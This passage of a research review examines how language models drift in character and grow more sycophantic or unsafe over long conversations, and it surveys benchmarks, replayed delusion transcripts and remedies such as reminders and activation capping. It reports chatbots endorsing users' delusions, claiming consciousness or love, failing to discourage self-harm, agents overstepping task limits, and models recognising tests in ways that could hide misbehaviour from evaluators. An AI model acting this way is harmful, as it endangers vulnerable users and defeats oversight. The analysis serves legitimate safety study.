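Long documents have little of this effect. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models up to 512,000 tokens of facts about an invented universe, then asked questions with false premises. The models accepted the premise at most 8.3% of the time at any length, though some refused to answer 79% to 90% of questions near the limit of what they could handle. The documents contained no earlier replies for the model to be consistent with. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two models Eliav tested at the full length,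 are also much newer than Prasad's, so the low rates may partly reflect better training.

### Telling empathy from sycophancy

Pulipaka and colleagues designed FIGS (Factual Integrity and Grounded Support) to score a model's truthfulness and sympathy separately. Someone who has just lost a job for making a false accusation needs both, and a test that treats every kind word as a concession would penalise a model for giving both.

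In the running example, a team leader's colleague has missed a deadline. The leader is frustrated, suspects sabotage and wants the model to draft a complaint. On the sycophancy scale, the model fails if it starts calling the delay deliberate because the leader insists. It also fails if it keeps saying that intent is unproven after the leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate. The other scale, calibrated validation, covers how the model treats the person. The model fails if it ignores the frustration, exaggerates it into trauma, or pushes the leader to send the complaint.

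The benchmark applies seven rules for sycophancy and three for validation to 500 scenarios, each with five messages from a simulated user and five replies from the tested model. The simulated user responds to the model's replies, so the pressure it applies can differ between models. A judge model scores the whole conversation from 1 to 4 on each scale and identifies the rules the tested model broke.

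The eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested in September 2026 tended either to give in under sustained pressure or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. An ordinary sycophancy score would have counted that coldness as an improvement. The failure rates probably overstate failure in everyday use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, where only one made a particular DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. A single score for the whole conversation also can't show whether a model got worse from one turn to the next.

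Replies can be kind in tone but untruthful outside this benchmark as well. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares conversations in which a distressed user also has delusions with matched conversations in which the user is only distressed. When open models offered emotional validation, 73% to 81% of those replies were unsafe with deluded users, against 28% to 38% with users who were only distressed. The replies were kind in both cases, but with deluded users they validated the belief along with the feeling. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not enable harm in the baseline tests.

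This refines the finding that therapy-like conversations move models away from the default assistant persona. Emotional disclosure may change how a model speaks, but whether its reply is harmful depends heavily on what the user wants the model to confirm.

### The same message with and without a history

Early tests of how chatbots respond to delusions used escalating conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) ran eight models through 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, and all eight tended to perpetuate the delusion rather than challenge it. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over the turns of simulated conversations. In an escalating conversation, though, a worse reply at turn twelve could be a response to the twelfth message alone.

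*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) held the message constant. One of the researchers had played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation he could edit. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself Anima, claiming an emerging consciousness and helping Lee log evidence.

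The researchers gave this conversation to five other models as if it were their own. They sent each model the same 12 messages with no prior conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116 turns. One message proposed stopping psychiatric medication, and another asked whether the model was conscious.

Human raters then scored the replies from 0 to 3. The risk score covers accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score covers challenging the delusion, showing concern, suggesting outside help and calming the conversation.

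| Model and score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, safety | 1.71 | 2.71 | Little further change |

The same history made some models more dangerous and others safer. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08, much as GPT-4o's did. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its later rise was not quite statistically significant.

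The averages for 116 turns may not be directly comparable with those for shorter histories. Nicholls and colleagues sent a few messages only after the full conversation, and the overall averages they report add up only if the 116-turn figures include those messages. The change from no history to 50 turns is a cleaner comparison, and it already shows the two groups diverging. The study also used only one reply for nearly every combination of model, message and history.

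GPT-4o adopted another model's persona, Anima, from a transcript. When asked about consciousness with no conversation history, GPT-4o said it was not conscious. After 116 turns of the transcript, it spoke as Anima and called itself "an emergent mind", although nobody had instructed it to be Anima and it had not written any of Anima's earlier lines.

Given the same lines, GPT-5.2 apologised for them. In one reply it wrote that it should have redirected Lee earlier, and it quoted his own words as a sign that he was relying on it too much. A long history is evidence about the user as well as about the model's persona. GPT-4o behaved as if it had mainly learned that its persona was Anima, and GPT-5.2 as if it had mainly learned that Lee was ill. Without the history, GPT-5.2 had little evidence of his illness and sometimes treated the delusion as philosophy or metaphor.

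Flattery doesn't explain the difference. The raters scored praise of the user separately, and those scores did not consistently rise and fall with risk. GPT-4o was only mildly flattering and was the least warm of the five models. Claude became warmer as the conversation history grew and reached the highest warmth score in the study, yet it remained one of the two safest models.

Grok's results suggest that a long history isn't always necessary. When Lee declared his love with no prior conversation, Grok replied that it had no emotions. When the researchers changed the message to call the model Anima and mention shared discoveries, Grok said it loved him too. A single message implying a role had the same effect on Grok as 116 turns had on GPT-4o. For a model this easily cued, it may make little difference whether a persona is introduced all at once or built up gradually.

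### Real delusional conversations

A researcher who plays a deluded user may write differently from someone who is ill, so *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers replayed 589 stretches of up to 20 messages, had newer models answer at each user message, and used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest.

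All the newer models behaved better than the original chatbots in most categories, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.4 gave replies in the delusional category 15.6% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original logs. Grok 4.20 improved least, by 16 points. Part of the improvement comes from the researchers choosing stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o gave replies in this category only 50.3% of the time when it answered the same messages again.

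Moore and colleagues measured the effect of a longer history, only with GPT-5.4, by adding earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short history and 41.1% of the time with 350 more messages.

The researchers controlled for the share of earlier replies that already showed the behaviour, because the extra messages might have this effect only by giving the model more bad replies to imitate. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of relationship behaviours by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero.

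The behaviours that increased include declaring love, claiming a unique bond with the user and overstating the model's sentience. These are part of the character the model presents, while the sycophancy category covers praise, flattering summaries and dismissing evidence against the user's ideas. A longer history therefore changed how GPT-5.4 presented itself more than how much it flattered the user. In one example, a user reminded the chatbot of their promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 Mini answered that it had no feelings in the human sense, while the full GPT-5.4 replied that the user had succeeded.

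This may be compatible with the finding that GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with a longer history. GPT-5.2 improved between no history and 50 turns and then levelled off, whereas GPT-5.4 already had up to 20 messages before the researchers added more. A well-trained model might use the first part of a conversation to recognise that the user is unwell, then gradually respond less safely as the conversation continues. Claude's safety score also dropped slightly between 50 and 116 turns. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models, users and judges. Running one model at many conversation lengths, starting from zero, would test it.

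In Moore and colleagues' replay, GPT-5.4 continued a conversation it hadn't written, as in other tests with borrowed transcripts. The replay also left out memory and any system prompt from the original product, either of which could make the real situation worse than the test.

A model can recognise a delusion and still handle it badly. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 came to describe the user's experiences in clinical terms but continued to match the user's language and kept its directive tone. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a clinical view quickly and then recommended that the user disengage, before there was much chance to explain anything or test the belief against reality. A score that measures only whether the model endorsed the delusion would miss both problems.

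### What the model states and what the user believes

Papers on this subject often describe a model's "beliefs" as changing. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) gives the word a meaning that researchers can test. A stated belief is the answer y that a model gives to a question x about what it believes. A belief shift is a change in the probability of that answer once the model has accumulated some context c:

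p(y | x, no context) → p(y | x, c)

The same definition applies to actions, such as which tool the model uses. The influence can be intentional, as when another agent tries to persuade the model, or unintentional, as when the model reads or does research for a task. An assistant could change its answers about a political question after a day of summarising one side's articles, even if no user tried to influence it.

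A model can shift in this sense and still retain the relevant knowledge. In one of Nicholls and colleagues' tests, Gemini had the full conversation with Lee in its context and had been reinforcing his delusions. When the researchers revealed the test and asked for an assessment, Gemini accurately stated that it had missed the signs of a crisis and helped build the delusion. GPT-4o defended its behaviour. Gemini's result resembles the Darwin experiments, where the persona changed what Llama asserted more than what it represented as true. This knowledge is of little use to a user who never steps back from the conversation to ask for such an assessment.

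The user's beliefs can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. The trade news site PPC Land describes a mathematical model from MIT in which an ideally rational user talks to a chatbot for 100 turns. The chatbot gives a sycophantic reply with probability π and an impartial one otherwise. The researchers counted how often the user ended up 99% confident in something false.

With π = 1, this happened half the time, because the replies carried no information about the truth and the user became certain of whichever view they had happened to voice first. Even with π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. The chatbot in this simulation never drifts, but even a mild, constant tendency to agree is enough to cause false beliefs if the conversation is long and the user treats each reply as fresh evidence.

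### OpenAI's statements on long conversations

In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement on how ChatGPT handles users in distress. The news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes OpenAI's admission that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when the user first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its rules.

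The admission matches what happened to GPT-4o in Nicholls and colleagues' study, though it doesn't give a rate or a cause. A model could fail late in a conversation because its safety training has less influence, because it has taken on a character, or because the latest message is harder to recognise as dangerous. Each cause would need a different remedy.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced a May 2026 update meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time from subtle or changing cues. In effect, the update uses the conversation history as evidence about the user. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rates,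 these percentages don't show how often the model still fails. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 from March 2026, before the update, so their results don't show whether it worked.

### Agreeableness on request

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether a model told by an operator to be agreeable behaves like one that has become agreeable over a long conversation. In this experiment, people used chatbots while making choices. The deliberately "More Sycophantic" chatbots were more sycophantic than every ordinary model in the comparison. The baseline chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were more sycophantic than about 65% of those models.

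Ordinary models have therefore not reached the level that designers can produce on purpose, and they don't seem to be approaching it quickly. The upward trend since 2024 is small and not statistically significant, and at that pace they would take about ten years to get there. Even the more sycophantic chatbots didn't polarise the participants' choices. But these figures describe chatbots giving advice on a decision, which is very different from talking to one for months about a delusion.

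This, together with Jain and colleagues' memory profiles and the accuracy instruction in FIGS, suggests that instructions strongly affect agreement and can change other parts of the character at the same time.

In the delusion studies, gradual histories produced a different kind of behaviour, such as claims to be conscious, which an operator doesn't request by asking for an agreeable assistant. To compare instructions and histories fairly, researchers could instruct one copy of a model to agree and give another copy a history of agreement, adjusting both until they accept the same share of false claims. They could then test which copy also claims to have feelings, and which goes back to correcting the user when the subject changes.

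## How to test whether a character holds

Researchers comparing an instructed character with one that developed in conversation need to know whether each is still present fifty turns later. They can ask the model who it is, give it a questionnaire, test its behavior, measure how much its answers have changed, or examine its internal activity. These methods can give different results for the same conversation, because a model may keep a character's name but lose its values, or the reverse.

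### Asking the character about itself

The easiest test is to ask the model its name. This detects complete failures, such as the agent that stopped answering as Paul, but it couldn't distinguish between the four Voldemorts in *Personascope*.

A questionnaire covers more, but the answers are still the model's own description of the character. *Stable Personas* (2026) compares such self-reports with observers' ratings at turns 6, 12 and 18, using about 20 conversations per model. For the study's default persona, Claude's self-report rose only from 18.4 to 19.4 between turns 6 and 18, while its observer score more than doubled, from 2.07 to 4.48. GPT 5.1's self-report hardly changed (16.0 and 16.2), but its observer score fell from 2.68 to 1.65. A researcher who had only the self-reports would have concluded that both characters held steady.

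One likely reason is that the questionnaire reminds the model of its role. A model playing a student with ADHD can infer from an item about losing concentration which trait matters, and answer correctly even if it has sounded attentive for ten turns. The observers could also be wrong, since a conversation may turn to subjects that give the character little chance to show its traits.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) used both methods in 3,952 conversations with simulated ADHD profiles. After turns 3, 6 and 9, the model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire as the character, and three other models rated only the latest three turns. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) added a test of whether the same instruction produces the same character each time. The model wrote a first-person account, such as a description of a typical day, in 50 separate runs per condition,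 and the raters filled in the patient's questionnaires from that account alone. A character could hold within every conversation and still differ between conversations, which would matter to anyone using it to train therapists.

### Distance from the first answer

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure drift without asking a judge to interpret anything. Before the conversation starts, they ask the character three questions, about the principles behind its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They ask the same questions again as the conversation goes on. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, E(A), and the drift at turn t is

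drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the first answer and Aₜ the answer at turn t. The result is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. To get one figure for a whole conversation, Luo and Laban take the area under the curve of drift against turns. With one measurement per turn, this is roughly the sum:

total drift ≈ drift(1) + drift(2) + … + drift(T)

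If the cosines over three turns are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88, the drifts are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12, and the total is 0.27.

The testers ask their questions in a separate copy of the conversation, because otherwise the model could stay consistent just by copying its answers from the previous check.

The total doesn't show when the change happened. A character that moves by 0.11 at the first turn and stays there for ten turns has a total of 1.10, and so does one that drifts steadily from 0.02 to 0.20 over ten turns. The total also grows with the length of the conversation, so a study comparing conversations of different lengths should divide it by the number of turns.

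Distance also doesn't show the direction of a change, since a score of 0.15 could mean that Marie Curie moved toward a generic chatbot or toward Voldemort. An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so "I would never mislead a patient" and "I would mislead a patient" may lie close together. A harmless rewording also changes the score. Some movement is legitimate. One question is what guides the character's decisions "in this situation", and someone who has just had good advice about a debt should answer it differently. Neutral conversations of the same length would show how much distance to expect from a character that hasn't changed in any important way.

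### Behaviour and internal activity

Behavioural tests, such as a set of harmful requests, come closest to measuring what matters for safety. *Persistent Personas?* cuts the same dialogue at different lengths and puts the same questions after each cut, which is probably the best way to use these tests. But behavioural tests detect only the behaviour their designers looked for. A model playing Marie Curie refuses to help with a poisoning, and so does the default assistant, so harmful requests produce the same score whether or not the persona has faded. Detecting rare failures also takes a very large number of runs.

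Internal readings don't rely on the model's answers, but they require access to its internal activity, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading commercial models. A reading also captures only what its direction represents, so the Assistant Axis couldn't separate the angel from the demon. In *ContextEcho*, steering restored a model's position on the axis without restoring its answers. A change in a reading is best treated as a reason to check the behaviour, at least until someone has shown that the two change together in the kind of conversation being tested.

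### What can distort the result

Most experiments replace the user with another model, and the choice of model can change how stable the character looks. Luo and Laban embedded everything a character said in each conversation and checked whether the most similar other conversation came from the same character. It did 96% of the time when GPT-4o mini played both the characters and their partner, but 50% of the time when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the partner and GPT-4o mini still played the characters. A study with one simulated user therefore can't separate how well a model holds a character from the effect of that simulated user.

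The simulated user is also playing a character, which may fade during the conversation. Luo and Laban suggest that models trained as assistants tend to slip back into giving advice when their role is to seek it. A fixed script avoids this and gives every model the same messages, but a scripted user can't react to the model's replies. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* tested both approaches, using nine prepared messages in one version and a partner that asked its own follow-up questions in the other. If a character holds with the script but not with the free partner, the cause may lie in the interaction.

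The software used to run a test can cause a character to drift. Chat models learn to expect labels that mark each message as the user's or the assistant's, and when two models share one transcript, the labels may not match each model's own point of view. With this setup, human annotators found that one copy of GPT-4o mini took on its partner's role in 82% of the conversations they sampled. They found no such cases when the software marked each model's lines as its own and the rest as its partner's. Some of the drift seen in two-model experiments may therefore come from labelling rather than a weak character.

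A different difficulty arises when another model wrote the conversation history, as in a large test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report published with that model. OpenAI took 54,218 recorded coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation fixed and had GPT-6 Astra write a new final turn. Several models had produced the original histories. The method keeps the tasks realistic, but because only the last turn is new, it can't show a model making its own situation worse one reply at a time.

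Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, against 0.76% for the original traffic. The simulated tool results, or replies Astra hadn't written, might have given the test away. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it otherwise would, leading a researcher to conclude wrongly that its character is stable. OpenAI checked for this by leaving out tasks where Astra or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed such awareness. In the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

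That is reassuring, but the check only finds awareness that the model writes down. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found such awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. When comparing the two routes to a persona, the main worry is that the model may recognise one as a test more often than the other. A series of odd messages coaxing the model into a character may look more like a researcher's work than a system prompt does.

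A judge model that knows which character to expect can see it in a neutral reply. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* and *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* both hid the persona instructions from their raters. This isn't always possible, because a judge has to know both roles to tell whether a model has taken over its partner's. Luo and Laban used a judge for this task, and where role-swapping was common, human annotators agreed with 97% of its flags. In the relabelled conversations, the annotators found no role-swapping, but the judge flagged between 3% and 24% of them, depending on the pair of models. So when a judge looks accurate on a model that fails often, most of the failures it reports for a model that rarely fails can still be false positives.

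Question wording can matter as much as any of this, as it did for Voldemort in *Personascope*, so a test has to use exactly the same questions for personas built up over a conversation and those set by instruction.

### A fair experiment

Suppose we want to know whether a model gives harmful advice more often when it is instructed to play a cynical old stockbroker who thinks rules don't apply to him, or when that character develops over a conversation. The experiment needs six groups of conversations with the same model.

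| Group | System prompt | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, short | Describes the broker | Dry questions about the stock market | None |
| Instructed, long | Describes the broker | Dry questions about the stock market | Neutral chat |
| Elicited, short | Ordinary, same length | Questions that draw out the broker | None |
| Elicited, long | Ordinary, same length | Questions that draw out the broker | Neutral chat |
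| Neutral, short | Ordinary, same length | Dry questions about the stock market | None |
| Neutral, long | Ordinary, same length | Dry questions about the stock market | Neutral chat |

The dry questions keep every group on the same subject, so finance alone can't explain a difference between them. Researchers write all the user's messages beforehand, and the model writes all its own replies, which are limited in length so that the groups have similar token counts. The neutral groups show how a hundred rounds of ordinary chat affect the model without any broker.

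The instructed and elicited personas should start out equally strong. In a pilot, the researchers can reword the system prompt until the two brokers score about the same for identity and manner after ten rounds. In the main experiment, they should keep every conversation, including those where the broker never appeared. Dropping these would leave the elicited group with only the runs where the model was most susceptible.

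Each conversation ends with the same ten questions, each asked in a separate copy of the conversation so that no answer can influence another. The judge sees only a question and its answer. Deleting the broker's description from an extra copy of each instructed conversation, just before the questions, would show whether the character persists without its instruction.

The number of conversations depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Say that one group gives harmful answers 10% of the time and another 20%. For independent answers, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is

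n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With the numbers filled in,

n = 7.84 · (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

or about 200 answers per group. With 20 conversations and one question each, as in some stability studies, the expected result would be two harmful answers against four, which could easily be chance.

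Ten questions per conversation seem to reduce the requirement to 20 conversations, but answers from the same conversation aren't independent. In one run the broker takes over completely and most of the answers are bad, while in another he barely appears. If the correlation between answers from the same conversation is 0.3, the required number of answers grows by a factor called the design effect:

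1 + (10 − 1) · 0.3 = 3.7

Each group needs 196 × 3.7, or about 725, answers. At ten answers per conversation, that is 73 conversations per group and 438 across all six groups.

Asking more questions than that hardly helps. Fifty per conversation would only reduce the number of conversations needed per group to 62, and no number of questions could reduce it below 59, because the variation between conversations remains. The correlation has to be estimated from the pilot. If it were 0.6, the same experiment would need 126 conversations per group.

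These numbers are enough to compare two groups. Testing whether one route fades faster is harder, because it means estimating how the gap between the routes changes with length, and that estimate combines the errors of four groups instead of two. Detecting a ten-point change in the gap takes about 146 conversations in each group, roughly twice as many. The result would still apply only to one broker, one model and ten questions.

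### What developers publish

The system cards from autumn 2026 contain more long-conversation tests than character tests. OpenAI tests how models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm by having a simulated user talk to the model and react to its replies. OpenAI checks every reply against its safety policies and reports the share that comply. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI chose the test cases because earlier models had handled them badly.

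The overall percentage of good replies doesn't show where in a conversation the bad ones occur. A model that gave one bad reply at the end of every twenty-reply conversation would score 95%, and so would a model that gave just as many bad replies but spread them evenly across turns. The first would have a serious problem with long conversations. Publishing the score for each turn would distinguish the two, and OpenAI presumably has the data.

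OpenAI also uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. This is a demanding test of resistance to deliberate attack, but a person drifting into an intense friendship with a chatbot isn't attacking it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update on two related models, includes both kinds of test.

Anthropic groups its multi-turn results by type of harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled conversations about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse, and conversations about mental health about equally well. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed similarly to Mythos 5, and that safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product improved the model's handling of harmful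 requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, as they had with Opus 5. An instruction evidently keeps some of its effect over several turns, which fits gradual fading better than sudden loss.

Transluce, a research organisation, published a broader independent test in August 2026. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 variants of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Transluce made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for support. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide, where the model may be speaking as a character. The conversations averaged a little over 20 messages, far fewer than the 116 turns after which GPT-4o began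 to speak as Anima.

None of these scores measures whether a model keeps the same identity, manner and values from turn to turn, or whether a character set by a system prompt behaves differently from one that grew out of the conversation. A model could become steadily more mystical or more devoted to its user and lose no points until it broke a policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describe newer models that the two companies released in November.

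The closest published measure of the effect of length comes from OpenAI's tests of its always-on agents, called dots. Each agent did a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one, while the limits on what it was allowed to do often changed without anyone saying so. OpenAI flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. It found no severe breaches in either case.

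Longer runs offer more chances to make a mistake, so the higher rate may not mean that the agent grew careless. If any of the seven tasks in a short run could lead to a flag, a rate of 8.6% implies a risk of about 1.3% per task. The same risk over twelve tasks would produce flags in about 14% of runs, so the extra tasks alone would account for more than half of the increase. The rest could be chance or a real effect of length. But if OpenAI scored only the last task, the extra tasks would not explain any of the increase this way, and the figures would be much stronger evidence that the agent's judgement gets worse as it works.

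## Ways to keep a character steady

An operator can steady a character by adding text to the context. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also adjust its internal activity or train it further. Some of these methods protect an instructed persona, and others protect the default assistant.

| Remedy | What it changes | Which character it protects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona reminders | Text | The instructed persona | Control of the context |
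| Periodic grounding | Text | The default assistant | Control of the context |
| Split-softmax | Internal activity | Whichever character the system prompt describes | The model's weights |
| Activation capping | Internal activity | The default assistant | The model's weights |
| Character training | Weights | The trained character, which becomes the new default | The model's weights and training data |

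### Reminding a model of its persona

An instructed persona can fade even while its description is still in the context, so the obvious remedy is to remind the model of it. In September 2026, Leins and colleagues tested when to give a reminder and what to include in it, using their 28-turn conversations with a simulated student whose ADHD symptoms were strong or moderate. After every four turns, four judge models that hadn't seen the persona description rated 18 symptoms in the latest messages, for a total score between 0 and 54.

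Some conversations had reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, a reminder came only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value in that conversation. The reminder either repeated the full description or pointed the model back to its system prompt in two sentences.

In another group, a monitor model compared the latest rating of each symptom with the first and wrote a new instruction of two to four sentences. If the student had become too composed, for example, the monitor might suggest that the student interrupt the friend or lose track of a story.

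Each row below covers 200 conversations.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Written by the monitor | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

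The 87% figure overstates the monitor's benefit because it covers only the period after the second check. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with the monitor and 19.9 without any reminder, so the loss was about 61% smaller. Most of the loss with the monitor came before it could give a reminder. After that, the score fell by 0.32 points per check, or only 1.6 points over the last five intervals. A first reminder at turn 2 or 4 might therefore preserve much more of the character, but Leins and colleagues didn't try one that early.

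Reminding a model only after its score crossed the drift threshold gave no overall advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, with the median conversation needing four or five of the standard ones, compared with three on the schedule. One likely reason for the lack of advantage is that a model has already drifted by the time its score crosses the threshold.

The reminders also wore off quickly. When the model received the full description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points over stretches with a reminder and fell by 5.19 over stretches without one. The second figure includes the steep early decline, so it exaggerates the contrast. The software deleted each reminder after a single reply, and the effect might have lasted longer if the reminder had stayed in the context.

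The monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so its advantage may mean only that the student displayed more symptoms, without becoming any more convincing. The monitor was also designed to restore the first score, so it would have preserved a caricature of ADHD if the model had opened with one.

Repeating the full description on a schedule is probably the sensible choice for most operators. It needs no monitor, and it slowed the decline of the moderate persona, on which the two-sentence version had no significant effect. It would also work when software has dropped the persona prompt, as happened to the agent Paul, whereas a pointer to the system prompt would refer to a missing description.

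### Grounding the default assistant

Text added during a conversation can also protect the default assistant from a user's unsupported beliefs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this with nine simulated users in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. Each user had three 12-turn conversations. The researchers grounded the chatbot periodically in one, gave it a safety-minded persona once in another, and did nothing in the third. Two judge models scored each conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot confirmed the user's beliefs.

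Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). The comparison covers only nine users, but the differences were consistent. The significance test reverses the signs of the nine differences in all 512 possible combinations. The reported p-value of 0.0078 means only four of these combinations gave a result as extreme as the real one.

The single safety instruction did about as well as periodic grounding. Their averages differed by 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18, so repetition added little if anything. That may not hold for longer conversations, because the effect of a single instruction has little time to fade in 12 turns.

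The judges may also have reacted to style, since a cautious tone might have earned a better score by itself. Liu and colleagues removed the intervention prompts before scoring, but a simple classifier could still identify the condition from the chatbot's replies in 15 of the 27 conversations, compared with nine expected from guessing. No published study appears to have repeated the pilot with real users or human judges yet. Its main finding does fit Prasad's result that a few corrections scattered through an invented history made models much less sycophantic.

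Reminders of this kind can annoy the people they are meant to help. *The long conversation problem*, an opinion piece in UX Magazine, calls one such reminder "dehumanizing surveillance". Claude received it automatically in long conversations, and users could read it in Claude's thinking logs. According to the piece, the reminder told Claude to drop its enthusiasm, look for flaws in the user's ideas and watch for symptoms of mental illness. One critic's complaint doesn't show how often the reminder did harm or good, but Pulipaka and colleagues saw a similar coldness when they instructed models to put accuracy first.

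### Strengthening the system prompt from inside

Split-softmax, the 2024 method from Li and colleagues, increases attention to the system prompt without taking up extra space in the context, as repeating the prompt does. Li and colleagues also compared it with classifier-free guidance, which computes the next token's probabilities with and without the system prompt and then exaggerates the difference. With guidance, the model followed its prompt very well in the first round but less well as the conversation went on. The comparison used only five system prompts and one model, LLaMA2-chat-70B, which is now very old.

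Split-softmax strengthens any instruction in the system prompt, so it would steady a villain as well as a tutor. It would steady the default assistant only if the prompt described that assistant.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues take the opposite approach and hold the model near its default whatever the prompt says. Activation capping sets a floor under the model's position on the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant's activity from that of other roles. At every token, it changes the activity h in a layer as follows:

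h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h,v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the floor. When the position is above the floor, the minimum is 0, so h does not change. When it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the position to τ.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, v is (1, 0) and τ is 3. A reply at (2, 5) has position 2, so the minimum is 2 − 3 = −1, and the formula moves the reply to (3, 5). A reply at (4, 1) is already above the floor, so it stays where it is. The formula never changes the second number. If an angel and a demon have the same position on the axis, the cap moves both by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

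Capping had useful effects only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. To choose the floor, they took the positions of 912,000 recorded replies from the default assistant and other characters, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability, and is roughly the default assistant's average position.

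They seem to have counted percentiles down from the assistant end, because they describe the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th. If so, about three-quarters of the recorded replies would fall below the floor, so the cap would affect most roles, not only extreme ones.

When Lu and colleagues repeated their test of harmful roles with capping, the share of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. The uncapped rates were 65% to 89%, so a drop of that size would leave roughly 26% to 35%, still far above the rate without a role.

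The cap did not reduce overall performance on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few scores slightly. But the researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and used these same tests to pick the best, so the result would probably be a little worse on new material.

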